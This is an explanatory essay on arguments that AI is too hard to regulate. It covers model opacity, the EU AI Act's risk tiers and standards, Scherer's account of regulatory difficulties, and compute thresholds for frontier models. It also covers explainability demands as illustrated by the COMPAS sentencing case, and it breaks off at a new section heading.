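# Arguments that AI is too hard to regulate, and what they mean for ethics-based regulation

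## Ethics-based AI regulation and the claim that it cannot work

Ethics-based AI regulation consists of rules, binding or voluntary, that require artificial intelligence to conform to moral values such as fairness, transparency, safety and human control. The best-known binding example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Companies, professional bodies and governments have also issued many guidelines and codes that no government enforces directly, which lawyers call soft law. Critics of both binding and voluntary rules argue that AI is too hard to regulate in this way. Some mean that no rule could work, others that the present rules do not work, and others that rules could work but their burdens would outweigh their benefits. Writers often confuse these claims, offering evidence for one as if it supported another.

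### How engineers build a model they cannot read

Much of the difficulty comes from how engineers build current AI systems. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A program that screens job applications might contain a line rejecting anyone without a driving licence, and an inspector can find that line in the code and ask whether it is lawful.

Deep learning, the technique behind almost all current AI, works differently. A deep learning model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, known as weights, in successive layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. To train a model that scores CVs, engineers might feed it the CVs of past applicants together with a record of whom the company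 hired. A training program measures the error, which is the gap between the model's scores and the recorded decisions, and calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error rises with that weight)

After many repetitions the scores come close to the recruiters' past decisions. At no point has anyone written down what a good candidate is.

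The engineers' code describes the arithmetic and the training procedure, but the criteria for choosing candidates lie in the model's weights, of which a large model has billions. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why an applicant scored badly, because no single weight stands for "years of experience" or "gap in employment". Any such feature that the model uses affects the score through many weights at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, traces the outputs of these models to billions of learned correlations that people cannot follow. A system is usually called opaque when its overseers cannot tell why it produces its outputs. Interpretability research tries to reduce this opacity by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

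Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are all first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further, for instance on people's judgements of their answers. The resulting general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions or rank CVs. A company that sells a hiring tool may therefore have built it on a model that another company trained.

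### Rules that act before harm and after it

Disputes about AI sometimes depend on what a writer means by "regulation". *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) takes three meanings from a standard textbook. The narrowest is a set of binding commands that a dedicated body applies. A wider meaning includes all the ways a state influences conduct, such as financial incentives, and the widest covers every kind of social or economic pressure, including market forces. A critic who calls AI impossible to regulate in the narrow sense may still recommend tax incentives or private standards, which count as regulation in the wider senses.

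Rules also differ in when they act. Ex ante regulation acts before harm occurs, through approval, testing or bans, so it depends on someone being able to predict how a product will behave. Ex post regulation acts afterwards, through lawsuits, fines and recalls, so it depends on the injured person noticing the harm and proving its cause. A rejected job applicant, for example, usually sees only the rejection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses this example to explain why it wanted an AI law. It says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

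### From voluntary principles to the AI Act

The first AI rules were voluntary. The Partnership on AI, an industry association, published its tenets in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, issued its Asilomar principles in 2017. Microsoft, IBM and Google followed with their own in 2018. The OECD, Singapore, Australia and China produced documents in 2019, the Pope endorsed a set of principles in 2020, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021. By 2019 there were already at least 84 such initiatives, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019).

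Chesterman finds the same six themes in virtually all of the documents written since 2018: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. None of them seems controversial, and the drafters spent comparatively little effort on what they would mean in practice. Chesterman also doubts that all six are needed as new principles, because accountability, non-discrimination and privacy largely require developers to obey laws that most countries already have. Mittelstadt goes further and argues that agreement on the words hides disagreement about what they require. This objection has since become part of a broader case against governing AI by principles.

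The EU's contribution to this literature was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. The group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It developed them into seven more practical ones, which Recital 27 of the AI Act recalls. Developers were to keep people in charge of their systems ("human agency and oversight"), make them safe and hard to break, protect privacy and handle data properly, be open about how they work, treat people fairly and without discrimination, consider the effects on society and the environment, and answer for the results. The principles were not binding. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere mostly stayed with guidance of this kind, while the EU chose binding rules.

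The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, and several of the guidelines' principles appear in the law. "Human agency and oversight" became a duty to provide human oversight measures. "Non-discrimination and fairness" appears mainly as a duty to use high-quality data to minimise discriminatory outcomes. "Societal and environmental well-being" has no obvious counterpart in the Commission's summary of the duties for high-risk systems.

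### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. The European Commission describes four tiers of risk.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces and schools; "nudification" apps | Banned |
| High risk | CV-sorting software; exam scoring; credit scoring; AI components in robot-assisted surgery | Strict duties before sale and monitoring afterwards |
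| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure or labelling |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; AI in video games | No new rules |

Most of the argument concerns the high-risk tier. A provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce risks, use suitable data, keep logs, write detailed technical documentation and inform the deployer, such as an employer using a hiring tool. The system must also allow human oversight and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and they will apply to providers of hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are stricter for models that may pose systemic risks because they are very capable or widely used.

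Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider does the checking itself. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, for example where the provider has not applied the relevant standards. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

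The requirements are broad. A law that requires "appropriate" oversight or a "high level" of accuracy does not specify how much is enough. EU product law fills such gaps with harmonised standards. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to these standards. Committees of experts from industry, academia and civil society write them at two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard is optional, but under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the product does not comply.

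The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Only one was in place by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* briefing. That standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, so it covers how a provider runs its organisation. It sets no threshold for how accurate or fair a hiring tool has to be. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

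A moral value is restated several times before it affects a product. Fairness, for example, starts as a word in a guideline, becomes a legal duty about data, is due to become a clause in a technical standard, and ends as an entry in a file that the provider checks. Critics object to every step.

### Three claims about difficulty

A company might sell software that ranks job applicants. If it trained the model on the past decisions of recruiters who favoured men, nobody can tell from the weights how much of that bias the model has learned.

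If no rule could work, lawmakers should stop trying to regulate software that ranks applicants. But the claim that no rule could work is very strong, because a single workable rule refutes it. Regulators could ban such software without understanding the model's weights, so a defender of the claim has to show that a ban would fail too, perhaps because nobody could define the banned software or detect its use. Proofs that AI cannot be made safe do not show this. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and concludes that the law should be harsher. It calls for regulators to presume that such models violate data protection and discrimination law, even when nobody can produce the evidence, and for a moratorium on deploying them at scale.

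The claim that present methods do not work is an argument for redesigning them. Stanovsky and colleagues identify two assumptions behind current laws and proposals: that regulators can assess a model before its release, and that its scores on benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions) indicate whether it will be safe in use. They reject both assumptions unless there is a major breakthrough in interpretability. But they still aim to protect people, and they still divide systems by risk. High-risk systems would need audits of their real-world outputs and a human involved in decisions, while lower-risk systems would carry warnings. For the hiring tool, a recruiter would make the decision and an auditor would examine whom the tool had ranked highly.

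Other critics of present methods want a better test before sale. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework states what level of risk is acceptable or how to verify compliance mathematically, and proposes statistical certification. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, concede that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, that frequent updates make any one-off test outdated, and that evaluation methods are immature. They still think standards can work if tests check whether measured properties stay within stated limits and each sector sets its own thresholds. The disagreement with Stanovsky and colleagues is about whether statistical evidence can be good enough to certify a product when nobody has a theory of what causes its behaviour.

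On the third view, rules could work but would be too burdensome, and the remedy is to weigh their burdens against their benefits. Chesterman accepts that governments may have good reason to hold back where rules would constrain innovation or impose unnecessary burdens. In a working paper, Ebers (2024) criticizes the AI Act for, among other things, lacking an analysis of benefits against risks and placing double burdens on companies that already answer to the laws of their own sector. The EU has conceded part of this point. The recitals of its *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attribute it to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. This shows that the burden was heavier than planned, but not that it exceeds the benefits. For the hiring tool, the comparison would weigh the provider's expenses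 and the loss of any useful tools that never reach the market against the unfair rejections that the rules prevent. It would also have to include discrimination by the recruiters who do the work when no tool is available.

### Goals and means

Critics of ethics-based regulation can attack its ethical goals or the means of reaching them. In hiring, for example, one goal is that employers should not reject women for being women. The means might include a duty to explain each score an AI tool gives, a certificate before the tool is sold, and a recruiter who can overrule its ranking. Any of these may fail without discrediting the goal. Chesterman similarly treats transparency as a precondition for understanding and judging conduct, not as an ethical principle in its own right. If a regulator could detect discrimination from the tool's results alone, the failure to explain individual scores would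 matter less. Some critics do attack the goals, usually by arguing that a term such as "fairness" has no single meaning that a law could enforce, and better testing would not answer that objection.

Arguments that AI is too hard to regulate come from several fields. Some lawyers hold that legislators cannot define AI, find everyone who develops it or change the law as fast as the technology changes. Others argue that AI systems are too opaque for anyone to supply the explanations the rules require. Computer scientists argue that passing a test before release guarantees little about how a system will behave afterwards, and some cite mathematical proofs that no general method of checking that behaviour can exist. Ethicists object that ethical principles are too vague and too weakly enforced to guide developers. Statisticians have shown that several reasonable measures of fairness usually cannot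 all be satisfied at once. Critics also point to the record of the laws that New York City, Colorado and the EU have passed.

Many of these critics want to replace the present rules with limits on what AI may be used for, liability for harm, compulsory insurance, industry self-regulation, or private regulators that compete for customers under a government licence. These alternatives raise some of the same questions as the present rules. For example, a court that awards damages against the maker of a biased hiring tool still has to decide what counts as bias.

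## Defining AI, finding its developers and keeping up with change

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer gave the classic account of why AI is hard to regulate in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), five years before the EU proposed its AI Act. Scherer compares AI with typical dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology, industrial pollution and mass-produced goods. These required expensive plants with workers on site, so regulators could easily find out who was creating a danger and where. AI has no agreed definition, its makers may be unable to foresee or control what it does, and people can develop it almost anywhere.

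### Scherer's list of difficulties

Some difficulties arise only once a system is in use. A program that keeps learning after it is sold may do things its designers did not foresee, which makes it harder for a court to hold them liable. People may also lose control of it. Scherer calls the loss "local" when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and "general" when no human can. An employer that cannot stop a faulty hiring tool has lost local control, but general control remains if the vendor can still switch the tool off. Share-trading programs already act faster than any person can intervene, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 their interaction had a massive economic impact very quickly.

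Scherer points out that the danger of losing control of AI does not make it harder to regulate development beforehand. Lawsuits and fines come too late for a disaster that nobody can stop, so this danger is a reason to rely on approval, testing and bans.

AI is hard to regulate before release mainly because of how people develop it. Scherer names four features of this process, two of which have easily confused names.

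| Scherer's term | Meaning | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Discreetness | Development needs little visible infrastructure | A programmer writes CV-ranking software on a laptop, and no regulator knows |
| Diffuseness | Contributors to a project work in many places | Volunteers in several countries improve the software, and no single country has authority over all of them |
| Discreteness | Different people make the components without coordinating | A vendor combines a CV reader and a ranking model from two companies that have never dealt with each other |
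| Opacity | Outsiders cannot find out how the system works | The vendor keeps its code secret, and buyers cannot reconstruct it |

Scherer cites scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, as evidence that AI development is diffuse. Its users had modified it more than 18,000 times by April 2015. Contributors on one day that month included people in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and others who gave no location. Contributors to a library like this often cannot know who will later build on it. Scherer adds that even large firms could move their AI work abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive, because the work needed so little equipment.

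Despite these difficulties, Scherer concludes that effective regulation should be possible and proposes combining certification with liability. He therefore wants the law to adapt its methods, although later critics often cite the same difficulties to argue that regulation cannot work at all.

### The argument from definition

A law has to specify what it covers, and experts have never agreed on what AI is because "intelligence" is hard to define. The leading textbook of the time, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave eight definitions of AI in four groups: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally. Definitions based on particular human skills go out of date. Scherer quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as complaining that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Chess, for example, once seemed a mark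 of intelligence, but after a computer beat the best human player in 1997, people decided that chess did not require it.

Defining AI by its goals replaces one difficult word with another. If a goal is just a result that someone can state precisely, even a stamping machine has one. If a goal requires intention, lawyers must decide whether a machine can intend anything. A test based on rational action is no better, since it would cover harmless chess programs and miss erratic systems, which may be dangerous because nobody can predict them.

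John Danaher, a legal academic writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, restated the argument in premises:

1. If lawmakers cannot adequately define what they are regulating, it will be difficult to build an effective regulatory system.
2. Lawmakers cannot adequately define artificial intelligence.
3. Therefore, it will be difficult to build an effective regulatory system for AI.

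The conclusion is only that regulation will be difficult. Danaher doubts even this, because the conclusion depends on what counts as an "adequate" definition. If an adequate definition must give conditions that all AI systems, and only AI systems, meet, lawmakers will probably never find one. But they regulate energy, medicine and transport without such definitions. Danaher recommends that the statute use a vague and deliberately broad definition and that a regulator decide which systems deserve attention. Scherer largely agrees, observing that lawyers often have to write precise definitions of imprecise terms.

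The comparison with medicine shows that vagueness does not prevent regulation, but a broad definition of AI would burden many ordinary businesses. Each business that writes or buys software would have to find out whether the law applied to it. An employer with a spreadsheet that gives job applicants a point for every year of experience might need legal advice. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by specifying more carefully which software the law covers.

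The EU tried to do so. Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act therefore covers a model that has learned from past hiring decisions, but not the employer's spreadsheet. Lawyers can still argue about cases in between, such as a spreadsheet whose points come from a statistical analysis of past hires.

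A law about hiring could also avoid the term "AI" and apply to any software that ranks applicants. A general ban on sex discrimination does not need to mention software at all. Scherer's problem is more serious for laws that target the technology itself. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) reports that governments are increasingly considering such laws alongside rules for particular applications.

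Companies can also exploit a definition. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that developers learn to design systems to avoid legal categories, for example by splitting a high-risk system into parts or renaming it. A vendor might sell a tool that ranks job candidates as a "CV summariser". Paz infers this from the general theory of complex systems and does not measure how often it happens. Danaher's proposal offers some protection, since a regulator with discretion can judge the product by what it does rather than by its name.

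### Acting too early or too late

Even with a good definition, lawmakers have to decide when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is difficult.

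While only a few firms use hiring software, a government has little evidence of how it affects applicants. If the government waits until most large employers have bought the software and dismissed many of their recruiters, it will have much better evidence, but a ban would then leave those employers with no quick way to handle applications.

Early prediction is especially difficult for AI. Kolt (2024) argues that the gravest risks from AI are hard to foresee because progress in AI is too. Larger models trained on more data have acquired abilities such as translating text and answering bar exam questions, sometimes without warning, and harms can appear just as suddenly. Paz stresses the other half of the dilemma, which is that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines can make a course of development difficult or impossible to reverse.

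The dilemma is weaker than it looks, however, because it assumes that the difficulty of changing course is fixed. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. A government could allow hiring software for a limited period, require employers to keep enough recruiters to work without it, and collect data on the results from the start. It would then learn the software's effects from a small trial, before everyone had adopted it.

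The dilemma also applies mainly to new kinds of harm. People knew that discrimination was harmful long before hiring software existed. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary from the American think tank, separates familiar abuses such as fraud and discrimination, which existing laws cover, from AI's still unknown effects. It quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

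Technology also changes faster than legislators can write and amend rules, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Brookings compares lawmakers to Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT, which by then had gained more than 100 million users. The EU was already working on its AI legislation at the time. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

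The usual reply is that broad duties remain useful for longer than technical rules. Brookings proposes basing AI regulation on the common-law duty of care, which requires anyone who provides a product or service to identify and reduce its possible ill effects. A specialised agency would adapt its oversight as the technology changed. For example, a duty to take care that a hiring tool does not disadvantage women would still apply if vendors switched to another type of neural network or to a later technology, whereas a rule on how to test the original type would become useless.

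This reply is right about the wording of statutes, but someone still has to decide what the broad duty requires of a particular product. If a court decides, companies may wait years for an answer. In the EU, the decision falls largely to the committees that write the harmonised standards, and most of those standards are still missing. Broad duties move the pacing problem from parliaments to agencies, courts and committees, which can revise their decisions faster than a parliament can amend a law if they have the staff and expertise.

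### Who develops AI in 2026

Scherer expected discreetness to matter less in practice than in theory. Anyone with a computer could contribute to AI, but large companies had more money and staff and were already buying smaller developers. Google paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. Scherer predicted that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI systems for many years.

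This prediction has held up well for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers spend so much on computing, and use such large sites, that a regulator can easily find them. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its collection *AI scaling* that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

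Even when regulators know who the developers are, much of the developers' work is still discreet in Scherer's sense. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It proposes to publish figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Inspectors and reporting duties can address this lack of visibility, as they do in banking, but only if the regulator knows the developer exists.

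The leading companies also do not own most of the world's AI hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total is probably still under half when the AI laboratories of Google and Meta are included. Others have enough computing power to do a great deal of AI work, even if they do not train models as large.

Open-weight models are the clearest case of diffuseness. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on private machines and train it further. A regulator can identify the company that published the weights but cannot trace everyone who has copied them, and no government can recall copies from computers abroad. Danaher considers diffuseness and opacity the most serious items on Scherer's list. Diffuse development calls for international coordination, and he finds little encouragement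 in how countries have coordinated on climate change and nuclear proliferation.

Diffuse development is a much smaller obstacle to regulating hiring tools than to regulating users who want to stay hidden, such as a criminal who uses a downloaded model for fraud. A vendor might build a hiring tool on a model from another continent, but it has to sell the tool to employers who recruit in a particular country, and that country can impose duties on both the vendor and the employers.

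Separately made components cause more trouble in hiring. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research on hiring tools and analysed three laws that govern them. They describe systems that combine CV readers, ranking algorithms and filters from different vendors. A CV reader may show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. For instance, the CV reader might accurately record gaps in employment. If the ranking algorithm then deducts points for gaps and the employer interviews only the top tenth, women who took time off to raise children will lose interviews, although each component did what its maker intended.

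Scherer answers that courts have long divided liability among the makers of a car's components. The analogy helps only after someone has found the faulty part. As Scherer also notes, mechanics and manufacturers understand how the parts of a car interact, and few people have comparable knowledge of a hiring system. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the companies cooperated. This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to audit the complete system. An auditor can compare the shares of men and women the tool selects without knowing how each component works. This comparison can reveal that the tool disadvantages women, though it may not identify the component responsible.

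A law can also make one company responsible for the whole product, as the AI Act does with the provider. Article 25 requires the provider's suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give, but it exempts people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The volunteers behind a library like scikit-learn therefore don't have to make such an agreement, and the provider has to check their work itself.

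### Regulating by computing power or company size

Some lawmakers have tried to avoid the problem of defining intelligence by using a quantity that engineers can count. Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, which developers call its training compute. A common approximation for the first stage of training a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

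A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program calculates the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for 20 trillion tokens.

This hypothetical model would just exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models face stricter duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

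A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so both the developer and the regulator know in advance whether the rules will apply. Nobody has to decide whether the model thinks or has goals, and small projects are exempt without having to ask. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also suggests that the threshold will pick out the right models, because larger training runs have produced greater capabilities, and many of these capabilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm. But the paper advises regulators to update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

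A fixed threshold covers more models as computing becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

Raising the compute threshold creates the opposite error, missing dangerous models, if developers also learn to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Suppose the compute they need falls by two-thirds each year. A model as capable and dangerous as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below even the EU's threshold.

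Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence in December 2026 that this matters in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Its pseudonymous author worries that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters would miss dangerous models if developers could train them on smaller clusters.

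A rule that relied only on the 10²⁶ threshold would therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. SB 53 is less affected, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer subject to the law, and Kaplan's statement is about most Claude models, which allows for a few larger ones. But SB 53 requires a published report only before the release of a model above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a highly capable model below it without one. The EU's rules work better here because they still cover models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities are equivalent.

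Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about compute thresholds. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company regarded 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large AI developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

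Limiting the lower threshold to large developers would avoid burdening hundreds of small ones. Regulators can also judge a company's size from the revenue in its accounts, and a developer cannot escape the duties by stopping a training run just short of a limit. If the duties apply to the company as a whole, they can also cover models that it uses internally and never sells. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no product yet may have almost no revenue, and so may a small group that retrains an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

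Other measures may track ability more closely than compute does. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text after the first stage of training. If a developer found a better method and reached the same loss with less compute, its model would count as equally advanced. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who called the measure "directionally much better than just compute". Pachocki meant it for limits that companies set themselves. But Kaplan notes that the loss does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss may differ greatly in what they can do.

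None of these measures helps an applicant whom a hiring tool has unfairly rejected. A small company can train a biased CV-ranking model with a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations. Compute thresholds suit laws about the dangers of very capable models. A law about fairness in hiring has to define the purpose it regulates and apply to every tool employers use for that purpose.

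## Opaque systems and the demand for explanation

A law that applies to every hiring tool still has to cope with tools whose own makers cannot explain why one applicant outscored another. Some critics conclude that no regulator can control such tools. Their argument has two premises:

1. Regulators can oversee a system only if someone knows why it produces its outputs.
2. Nobody knows this about deep learning models.
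3. Therefore, regulators cannot oversee deep learning models.

Grieman and Early (2023), in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*, come close to stating the first premise. They consider preventing harm by holding developers and users liable or by making a regulator approve each system. Either way, they write, the responsible party "can only discharge their obligations if they can understand" why the system makes its decisions and can predict later ones with some accuracy. Chatham House, a British policy institute, supports the second premise by calling explainable deep learning an open research problem and "perhaps even a mathematical impossibility". Neither accepts the conclusion. Grieman and Early want to build explanation methods into regulation, and Chatham House warns against abandoning explainability just because it won't solve every problem.

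### Three kinds of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to understand an algorithm.

The first kind of opacity is secrecy, where a company or public body knows how its system works but does not tell anyone. Disclosure solves this problem. It need not be public, because a court or an auditor can examine a trade secret in confidence.

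The second is lack of expertise. A judge who receives a program's full source code may be unable to read it. Courts and regulators can hire specialists, and vendors can write documentation for non-programmers.

Burrell's third reason for opacity is the complexity of machine learning itself. Even engineers who can see every weight in a model cannot explain how it reaches its results, so disclosure and teaching people technical skills do not help much. A regulator can ask for a simpler model, support interpretability research, or use methods of oversight that do not require an explanation.

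Only complexity supports the second premise, because with the other two kinds of opacity somebody understands the system. In practice the kinds overlap. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that deep learning is opaque by nature, but that companies also have commercial reasons to keep it opaque, because they compete on speed and capability and treat disclosure as a cost. A vendor that calls its product too complex to explain may be keeping a short formula secret.

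### Secrecy in the COMPAS case

American courts and prison services use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives each defendant scores from one to ten, based on criminal records and an interview. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a challenge to this secrecy in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating among the reasons for refusing probation and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate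 information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed the factors.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal. Loomis could not examine the calculation, but he could check the inputs, because his report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could also use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had seen the same report as Loomis and said the sentence would have been the same without it.

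The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

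A warning that the weights are secret does not help a judge decide how much the score should count. The law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out that the trial judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) gives the example of a defendant who has just joined a drug treatment programme that the score does not take into account. A judge who does not know how many points the defendant received for age or past crimes cannot tell how far the programme should lower the estimate.

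COMPAS was not too complex to explain. In an earlier paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, the same researchers quote the formula for the violence score from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. With numbers added to tell the weights apart, it is:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

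The last three terms summarise answers to a questionnaire. A defence lawyer who had the weights and the rules for those summaries could do the sum on a calculator.

The guide may have been wrong. Rudin and colleagues examined the lowest score at each age in data from Broward County, Florida. These scores mostly belonged to people with no earlier record, for whom only age should matter. If the calculation were a weighted sum, the lowest scores would fall in a straight line as age rose. But the lowest general reoffending scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Northpointe replied that the guide's description was informal, and the researchers objected that it was an equation. The discrepancy mattered because the news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it concluded that being black raised a defendant's score even after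 allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this analysis was therefore invalid, and that nobody would have made the mistake if the formula had been public.

Secrecy does not seem to have made COMPAS more accurate either. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple predictor with two features did almost as well as COMPAS, which collects 137. In a later replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS was right in 65 per cent of cases and a basic statistical model in 68 per cent. A court could reasonably insist on a public formula when the secret one is no more accurate.

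The same demand would sacrifice more accuracy on complex tasks such as recognising images, where Grieman and Early say simple models perform badly. Reading whole CVs may be another such task. But a regulator could ask the vendor for evidence that its model picks better employees than a published points system does, and many vendors might find that difficult to supply.

### How the law judges people it cannot see into

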